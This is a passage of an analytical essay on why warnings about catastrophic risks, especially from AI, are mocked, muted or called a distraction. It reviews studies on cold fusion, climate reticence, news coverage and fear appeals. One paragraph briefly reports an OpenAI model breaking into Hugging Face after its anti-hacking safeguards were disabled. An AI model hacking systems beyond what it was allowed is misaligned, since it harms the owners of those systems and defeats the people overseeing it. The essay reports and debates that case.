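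Price expects such traps to do the most damage where looking into a question takes few resources and missing the answer would do great harm. Catastrophic risks from new technology fit that description. They are new and rare, and there is little data on them, so early work has to be speculative and tends to look like fringe science. When Price was planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of its topics seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered. They meant to use Cambridge's reputation to counter that impression.

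Incentives also discourage researchers from taking up disreputable questions. A researcher who does so alone suffers the damage to their reputation, while everyone shares the benefit if the warning turns out to be right. Even mild mockery can therefore deter work that would be well worth doing for society as a whole.

Cold fusion is an awkward example, though, because scientists had better reasons to doubt it than reputation. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that replies to an essay by Price, points out that fusion should produce gamma rays and that nobody had detected any. Messinger and colleagues count dozens of reports of unusual radiation, including gamma rays, but concede that these results have tended to be sporadic, poorly instrumented or impossible to reproduce.

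Price's own record as a judge of the field is mixed. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said he had a working reactor. Rossi's financial backers later refused to pay him an $89 million success fee. In 2019 three physicists judging Price's bets ruled against him on both Rossi and a second company. A physicist friend had trusted Rossi less from the start, partly because of his chequered past. The friend put more faith in a respectable team that had just reported particles travelling faster than light. Reputation was a good guide to Rossi but not to the team, whose result came from a badly connected optical cable.

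So the history is good evidence that a reputation trap can exist, but much weaker evidence that this one hid a great discovery. Price would say it hardly matters whether it did. He compares the scientists who dismissed cold fusion to reckless drivers, who are at fault even when they hit no one.

### Silence among people who agree

People may keep quiet about a worry that most of those around them share. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people in a group hold a view but wrongly think that most of the others do not. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) studied this among students at Pennsylvania State University. In a pilot survey, most students were on the concerned side of a scale of opinions about climate change, but only 30% of another group of 89 students realised that most of their fellow students were concerned.

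In the first of two main studies, 305 students who did not doubt climate change imagined working on a group project when the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Those who correctly believed that most students were concerned averaged −0.23, so even they leaned towards saying nothing. Those who believed that most students doubted climate change averaged −0.85. Students who thought that others were indifferent or divided did not differ significantly from the first group, so only an expectation of outright disbelief seems to make much difference.

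The students who expected an audience of doubters also thought they would seem less competent. This explained part of their reluctance, though only about 0.09 points of the 0.62-point gap. They did not expect to seem significantly less likeable, and the students' beliefs about other students did not predict whether they expected to seem "alarmist". If the same is true of experts, they may worry more about seeming incompetent than about seeming alarmist.

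In the second study, an experiment, groups of students in a classroom entered their opinions on electronic clickers. The experimenter then showed them an invented graph, presented as a summary of the room's answers, in which most of the class was either concerned or unconcerned about climate change. Students who expected to discuss climate change a few minutes later were more willing to do so if the graph suggested that the room agreed with them. Telling them that concern was rising or falling over the years made no detectable difference. The 194 participants included some who doubted climate change, and they were about as strongly affected, becoming more willing to talk when the graph showed an unconcerned majority. An apparent majority can therefore discourage a minority from speaking whether that minority is right or wrong. Everyone in a room saw the same graph, so the experiment had fewer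 independent trials than the number of students suggests.

These studies tested how students respond when they expect disagreement. They did not test ridicule, which could have a larger effect. Experts might be more sensitive than students, since their careers depend on seeming competent, or less sensitive, since they know the subject. Geiger and Swim do cite earlier research in which climate scientists also underestimated how concerned other experts were.

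The silence then sustains the mistake. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, S. J. Geiger (not the Geiger of the student experiments), who led a later study in several countries, explains that silence makes other people seem not to care, which leads to more silence. The second experiment suggests that finding out what people think and telling them is a fairly easy remedy. The 2023 statement on AI extinction may have worked partly in this way, by showing worried researchers how many eminent colleagues were willing to sign it.

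### "Least drama" in climate science

Experts who do speak may tone down what they say. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

They began by comparing the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models the IPCC used for its 2007 report. Temperatures, however, rose within the projected range, though in its upper part, and the first IPCC report had projected more warming than occurred.

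The most extreme outcomes were the easiest to leave out. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, the sea could rise by 3 to 6 metres over several centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers saw parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models simulated. The IPCC's scientists considered presenting several rough estimates, or describing their projection as a probable lower bound, but instead published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. That range excluded any rapid acceleration of the ice, which the report explained in a caveat. Several scientists soon published higher estimates, some of them up to two metres. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The scientists had good reason to call these quantities uncertain, but readers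 who see only the headline range will in effect treat them as zero.

Interviews suggested that some of this caution was deliberate. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each report had underemphasised the extreme possibilities. One reason he gave was the treatment of Ben Santer, a lead author whom the fossil-fuel industry "absolutely vilified" after the 1995 report.

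In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another government agency implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell", though by then a warning about an environmental danger may be too late to be useful.

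However, Brysse and colleagues think attacks from outside explain only part of the pattern. IPCC authors come from many countries, most of which lack America's climate politics. Scientists also value restraint for its own sake, and often take objectivity to mean playing down anything dramatic. The attacks push them in a direction they already favour, so much of their caution might remain if the mockery stopped. The need for consensus probably adds to this caution, because a committee can agree more easily on a moderate number than on a frightening one.

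A contributor to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argued that the examples show scientists preferring what they can quantify to qualitative reasoning, rather than avoiding drama. That explanation fits the ice-sheet case well, since the IPCC left out the part that its models could not handle. But avoiding drama would have led to the same omission, so the case is not evidence for one explanation over the other. The comparisons also involve only a few quantities, and several of them reuse the same data.

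RealClimate also objects that the "least drama" thesis lets people discount every scientist who disputes an exciting doomsday mechanism. This objection applies to any field, because if an expert's calm counts as evidence of hidden alarm, nothing the expert says can reassure anyone. Evidence that a group has understated some past risks is a reason to ask its members privately what they think, but it does not justify raising all their estimates.

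*Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) describes a dispute over whether scientists should be reticent. The climate scientist James Hansen fears that reticence leaves society unprepared, while others think it protects scientists from losing credibility through false alarms.

### AI researchers

For a long time, AI researchers mostly met the idea of an AI catastrophe in fiction. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, reviewed the possibility that people would lose control of intelligent machines. Yampolskiy (2021) reports in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel had read the arguments, so it was dismissing them rather than ridiculing them. But a student who read its conclusions could easily have decided that the subject was a bad one to start a career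 in.

Eleven years later, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested that the link with science fiction, and media reports that played on it, had put some academics off. Ridicule can account for only part of the absence of such agendas, since they also gave reasons unrelated to embarrassment. For example, computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do, and much of the relevant research was easier to explain in terms of smaller, present-day problems.

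The researchers' private opinions were less dismissive than the published literature might suggest. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12% wanted less. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This gap between private opinion and published work looks rather like the silence among the Penn State students, although respondents who supported work on AI's risks may have had much smaller harms in mind.

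Critch and Krueger treat poor discussion as a danger in itself, since a society that cannot talk sensibly about a risk will probably manage it badly. They describe other causes besides science fiction. Too many unreasonable alarms could make the subject embarrassing, so people who give warnings may bring some of the ridicule on themselves. Political parties could adopt opposing positions, as they have on climate change in the United States. Researchers might also stop sharing what they know for fear of spreading dangerous information. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying honestly, to each other and to the public, what they think AI will do.

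Worries about funding can also keep people quiet, even when nobody finds their work absurd. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors because they worried about its effect on funding for AI research.

Yampolskiy, who campaigns on the issue, also collected insults that critics had aimed at people worried about AI, among them "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and believers in a "nerd Apocalypse". Price calls such terms epistemic slurs, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Josh Habgood-Coote. They may partly describe a view, but they also express contempt for whoever holds it, and people can use them without being able to follow the scientific argument. "Doomer" is often used this way, though it is vague about what a person believes. Not everyone means such words unkindly. Wennerberg, for example,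 writes of "doomsayers" but assumes they are sincere. Yampolskiy engages in name-calling too, calling the most thoroughgoing sceptics "deniers" and likening them to people who reject climate science.

The ridicule continues. At a recent talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, the audience laughed when Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction have so little in common with those who protest against data centres. Researchers who sound frightened may look mad, but the dry manner that Wennerberg complains of does not solve the problem, because researchers who sound calm may look insincere.

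Experts do, however, now discuss AI catastrophe in public. Heads of leading laboratories and many employees of AI companies have signed public warnings. If ridicule still discourages discussion, it probably affects junior researchers, or scenarios that sound like film plots, more than the subject as a whole.

None of this testimony shows how many AI researchers have stayed quiet because of ridicule. An experiment could help by randomly assigning researchers to read either a mocking or a neutral report of the same warning, then asking whether they would sign a public statement or take on a related project. Comparing answers given under their names with anonymous ones would show how much they were holding back.

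### What can be said for mockery

Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. Price accepts that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded, and that reputation traps usually help science by letting researchers get on with ordinary work. Suppose that one fringe claim in 200 is right and that a proper test costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $200 million per success. That is too much to spend on most scientific curiosities, so a shared sense of what is silly saves a lot of money. The spending is justified when a success is worth billions, as a new source of clean energy or a correct warning of catastrophe would be.

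Scientists can turn down a weak claim without mocking it. A funder can reject a proposal and give its reasons, and the applicant can come back with better evidence. Mockery requires no reasons, which makes it easier but less accurate. It can also drive researchers away, and those with good reputations may leave first because they have the most to lose, while those who do not care what colleagues think will stay. This would help explain why Goodstein found so many crackpots in cold fusion.

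Ridicule may also fail to suppress a claim. People who mock a warning have to repeat it, and some of their audience may be hearing it for the first time. The targets can use the insults too, as Yampolskiy did by reprinting dozens of them in a paper arguing his own side.

Experts of very high standing can often ignore ridicule, but their standing does not always make the subject respectable. The physicist Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate, took up cold fusion after 1989. His reputation survived, but other physicists did not follow, and his biographers attributed his interest largely to sympathy for the underdog. Google had more success in giving the subject standing because it brought money, some 30 researchers and a paper in *Nature*. Warnings about AI have had both kinds of support, from prize-winning scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and from companies that pay for safety research. Mockery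 is most likely to silence young researchers with unfamiliar worries, who have neither kind of support, whether or not their worries are sound.

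## Whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Some critics want less talk of AI catastrophe, even if they would not mock it, because they think it takes attention away from the harm AI does now. This claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, was the main complaint in the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised. It assumes that people, newspapers and parliaments can deal with only so much at once.

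### What the critics claim

In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on the real harm AI causes "over the end-of-humanity hype". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise the critique as the claim that speculation about future AI diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the idea of existential risk from AI works mainly as an "ideological distraction". Part of its argument is that nobody observed sustained self-improvement or lethal misalignment in AI systems between 2023 and 2025.

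The complaint came up again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, posted on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026). Marcus replied that AI is already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world "has made the situation worse". His main reason is that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, a concentration of power he considers dangerous in itself. In another post, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complained that "doomsday noise" had drowned out many calmer predictions.

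In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says the dangers that urgently need laws include fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright violation and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who says that claims about existential threats can create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball's argument does not depend on bad faith, since he thinks Coxon was sincere.

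The hypothesis combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- People who hear about AI catastrophe worry less about present harms.
- News coverage of catastrophe displaces coverage of present harms.
- Governments and funders give catastrophe money, staff and legislative time that present harms would otherwise have received.

The word "distraction" also implies that the attention has gone to the wrong place. If debates about extinction halved the time a parliament spent on deepfakes, someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% might think that was justified, but Marcus and Ball would not. Evidence can show whether one subject displaces the other, but whether that is a loss depends on how large the risks are.

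### Effects on individual concern

In three online experiments, Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe takes individuals' attention from present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

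One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone or political slant.

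In Study 1, participants rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a given harm or be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures. The table shows the difference the existential headlines made, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

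| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
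| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and six of the seven estimates showed an increase in that concern.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Taken alone, this result would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. After adjustment for the number of tests, the P value was 0.051, just above the threshold.

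Study 3 found a small rise instead of a fall, with an adjusted P value of 0.67. A crude average of the two results, weighted by the number of participants, is a fall of about 0.09 points on a ten-point scale. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat of Study 2. All its participants were American, and they rated every statement about each kind of outcome, whereas people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The headlines may have a small effect on some people, or on people who consider one harm at a time, so "Do not distract", in the article's title, is a little too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

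Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include the end of humanity. A ten-point scale of significance probably does not capture a difference that large.

Rating risks separately also doesn't require people to choose between them. Someone can give both extinction and biased algorithms nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between the two. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies, but their main results use ratings. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two problems would test that trade-off more directly.

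An experiment with a single set of headlines also cannot show what happens in institutions. The participants read for a few minutes, whereas a minister may hear about extinction every week for a year and reorganise a department in response. By 2024 many people in the control group had presumably seen the previous year's news about AI and extinction. If that coverage had a lasting effect, it would have influenced all the groups, so comparing them would not reveal it.

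### News coverage

Existential risk was a small part of the news about AI's harms even after the warnings of 2023. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses 42,853 English-language articles about AI from outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarised the 47,731 negative effects that the articles described. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental risks.

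Such rankings depend on the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham and colleagues (2025) sorted 31,252 articles from six countries using a different list, which combines environmental and socioeconomic risks into one category, and that category came first. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

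Neither study compares coverage before and after the spring of 2023, so they do not show whether existential risk displaced other coverage. Paywalls also kept the researchers from reading most of the articles they found, and the data end almost two years before Coxon's post.

A comparison over time would still have to account for the growth of interest in AI as a whole. If coverage of AI's dangers tripled while the share about present harms fell from 90% to 60%, coverage of present harms would double. Critics of the warnings could cite the smaller share, and defenders could cite the increase in coverage, but settling the dispute would require knowing how much coverage present harms would have had without the talk of catastrophe.

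Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches from 2022 and 2023 that tested whether interest in existential risk draws attention from present harms. After controlling for general interest in AI, it found that when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized fluctuation), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence, since many other things could have influenced the searches, but it does not look like a general shift of attention away from present harms.

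The reaction to Coxon gives some examples on both sides. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society whom Ball quotes, said that claims like Coxon's always get huge coverage because they tap into primal fears. But some of the coverage was about present harms, including Branko Marcetic's article in Jacobin, *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). Marcetic argues that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and makes those who do not know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. If so, a frightening story about superintelligence could contribute to present harms even without taking attention away from them.

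Some of Ball's criticism concerns the quality of journalists' coverage rather than the amount. Ball recounts that when Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Journalists could resolve that complaint by asking better questions, without covering the subject less.

Ball also argues that stories of rogue machines draw attention away from the companies that run them. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Such coverage draws attention to the harm but may lead readers to blame the wrong party. Researchers could test this by giving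 each person one version of the story and asking who was responsible.

### Money, staff and laws

The best evidence of a trade-off comes from the British government in 2023. In March it published a plan for regulating AI that relied on existing regulators and included fairness among its principles. By November it had disbanded two advisory bodies with broad remits, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It had also held an international summit on AI safety and announced an AI Safety Institute. At a parliamentary hearing, the chair of a House of Lords committee suggested to the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, that the government had shifted its focus from opportunity towards safety and risk.

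The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) reports that the AI Safety Institute was to have about £400 million by the end of the decade, while a government competition to make AI fairer had £400,000. The thousand-to-one ratio is misleading because it compares years of funding for an institution with a single competition. The government also paid for university research on trustworthy AI, and officials said the institute would examine societal harms too.

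The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination, had no AI governance specialists, no data scientists and too little money to pursue legal remedies. The government had promised central teams to support and coordinate the regulators, but eight months later the regulators who gave evidence did not know what was happening with those teams. The committee attributed the delay to "prioritisation choices". We would expect this if the distraction hypothesis were true, but it does not show that the commission would have had more staff if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

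The government denied neglecting anything. Its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said its work had stayed balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Camrose conceded that the "tone" had shifted between innovation and risk, but said the government had disbanded the two advisory bodies to become more agile.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged that concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It was almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years, and thought it highly likely that none would within ten. It was at least as worried about losing commercial opportunities as about neglecting present harms. But its complaint about distraction applied to extinction, and it wanted the government to do more about smaller catastrophic risks, which it defined as those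 above 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage. Nobody had agreed on warning signs for these risks, and the committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" that needed immediate attention.

American examples fit the hypothesis less well. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

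These examples are part of their attempt to state the distraction argument with explicit premises. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They reject the claim about investment and find little support for the other premises. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates too, usually by playing risks down, so wealth and power explain technology executives' prominence better than talk of extinction does. Frightening politicians would also be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

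Swoboda and colleagues' reply does more to weaken this argument than to show that no distraction occurs. A few laws on deepfakes are not evidence of how many more there might have been without the talk of catastrophe, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible.

Donations raise the same problem. Marcus guesses that people who warn of AI doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. That money was diverted from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have given it to such work. Groups that deal with present harms, meanwhile, continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations can take months to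 decide on a grant, so these figures are weak evidence about any slower change.

### Whether the two concerns can reinforce each other

Warnings of catastrophe might also make people more concerned about present harms. In Study 1, the existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. That result held after the adjustment, but the smaller rises in Study 3 did not. Perhaps reading that AI could escape human control makes people trust it less in general.

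Many precautions would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. The UN panel treats the Hugging Face breach as evidence about loss of control, while Mitchell sees it as a case of poor security at OpenAI. Either view supports requiring companies to secure their test systems. The Lords committee wanted regulators to have powers to audit AI systems and impose meaningful penalties. A regulator could use those powers against a lender whose software discriminates or a developer whose model helps people make weapons.

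Measures against catastrophic risk and measures against present harms overlap only partly. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. Rules for frontier AI can also miss ordinary harms. One of Newsom's objections to the bill he vetoed was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might do as much damage or more. A company can use a simple program to reject job applicants unfairly, and a law that applies only to frontier AI would not help those applicants. Legislators can pass a separate law for such cases, as California did for deepfakes, but they need time for both.

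## What alarming messages and false alarms do

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that warnings of catastrophe do not make people care less about present harms. But alarming messages may frighten people without getting them to act, and a long run of warnings about events that never happen may lead people to ignore later ones. Psychologists have studied the first problem mostly in health campaigns and the second mostly in weather warnings, so anyone applying their results to AI has to allow for the differences.

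### How fear appeals work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't. According to a widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, people respond by making two judgements, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* calls perceived threat and perceived efficacy. They first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

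People who think they can do something about a danger tend to deal with it, for instance by getting vaccinated, while those who think they can't tend to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or finding fault with the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, calls these responses danger control and fear control.

On this theory, warnings of extinction from AI start at a disadvantage, because few readers can secure a laboratory or negotiate a treaty, and a poster reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL" suggests nothing else they could do.

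*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of the theory. It pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with a total of 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person who received the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

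Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they told people they could protect themselves and 0.21 when they did not. Messages without that assurance were about half as effective, but they still worked on average, which counts against the claim that they backfire. The comparison is between different studies, though, which may also have differed in other ways.

High fear had no detectable benefit over moderate fear. In 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, the difference in effect between the two was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). That range includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm, but the result offers little support for the idea that exaggerating would help a campaigner.

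Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not clearly different from zero. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk changed behaviour as well. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be, but many people may not see it as a risk to themselves. Fear appeals also worked better for things people do once (effect size 0.43) than for things they must keep doing (0.21). If this holds for AI, fear may be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them campaigning for years.

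About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, where people who follow the advice usually protect themselves. By contrast, someone who writes to a politician about AI puts in all the effort but receives a tiny share of any benefit. In some areas, there is also little evidence about what people do after seeing an alarming message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

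Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. But the average effect can be positive even if some messages do harm. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Researchers still disagree about how often messages backfire like this. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the argument goes back decades, and opponents say fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

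### Doom messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person's actions make little difference to it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to care about it, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

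Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each one they finished.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach, and it worked even on people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But it raised belief by at most 2.3 points out of 100, which was the gain from the most successful approach, making climate change feel closer in place and time. Average belief was already about 86, which left little room for it to rise.

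The doom message also reduced the number of trees people earned. Despair is one possible explanation, since planting a tree may seem pointless to someone who has just read about climate collapse. But the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some approaches still had negative effects, while five others had positive ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doom messages spread easily, but weaker evidence that they discourage effort.

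The doom message made people with low to moderate belief in climate change more willing to share information about the problem, but it also reduced their support for climate policies. An activist who judged the message by how widely people shared it would miss this loss of support.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

The AI studies are smaller, and most measured opinions within minutes of a message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

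Forced choices of this kind show which message people prefer, not how much effect each message would have. Suppose the jobs message would get 12% of readers to sign a petition and the extinction message 10%. The jobs message might win nearly every comparison, yet both would be worth using. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

The four authors work in advocacy and communications, at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They openly argue for mobilising the public and treat the test as confirming a case they had already made. But they also take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

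They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test did not check any of these explanations. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several predictions about mentions of death and found no support for them. But among studies that measured responses on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not. The confidence intervals barely overlap, so mentions of death may put people off.

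A randomised trial in Britain reached a similar ranking. According to the blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14, though these scores are not percentages of people who acted. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the trial more informative than a test of preferences. But the post is a second-hand account by someone who argues against leading with extinction, and it misreports one of the three explanations that Trippenbach and colleagues gave, so its summary of the trial may also contain errors.

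Campaigners may be able to combine several themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups the consultancy held that July and August. The most persuasive story began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face breach and finally to catastrophe. It worked with both conservatives and liberals, though focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would respond.

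Some audiences do respond to the argument about extinction itself. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with a moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35 and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded, and matched the answers of the 89 who completed the survey both before and after the event.

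The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but that is only one step up on the seven ranges people chose from. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers were the most likely to raise theirs, with 9 of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject doing so. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

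The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% agreed beforehand that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from its matched results, and the speaker helped write it. It shows that a sympathetic audience can become more worried in an hour, but not how the same talk would affect the public or whether anyone stayed worried.

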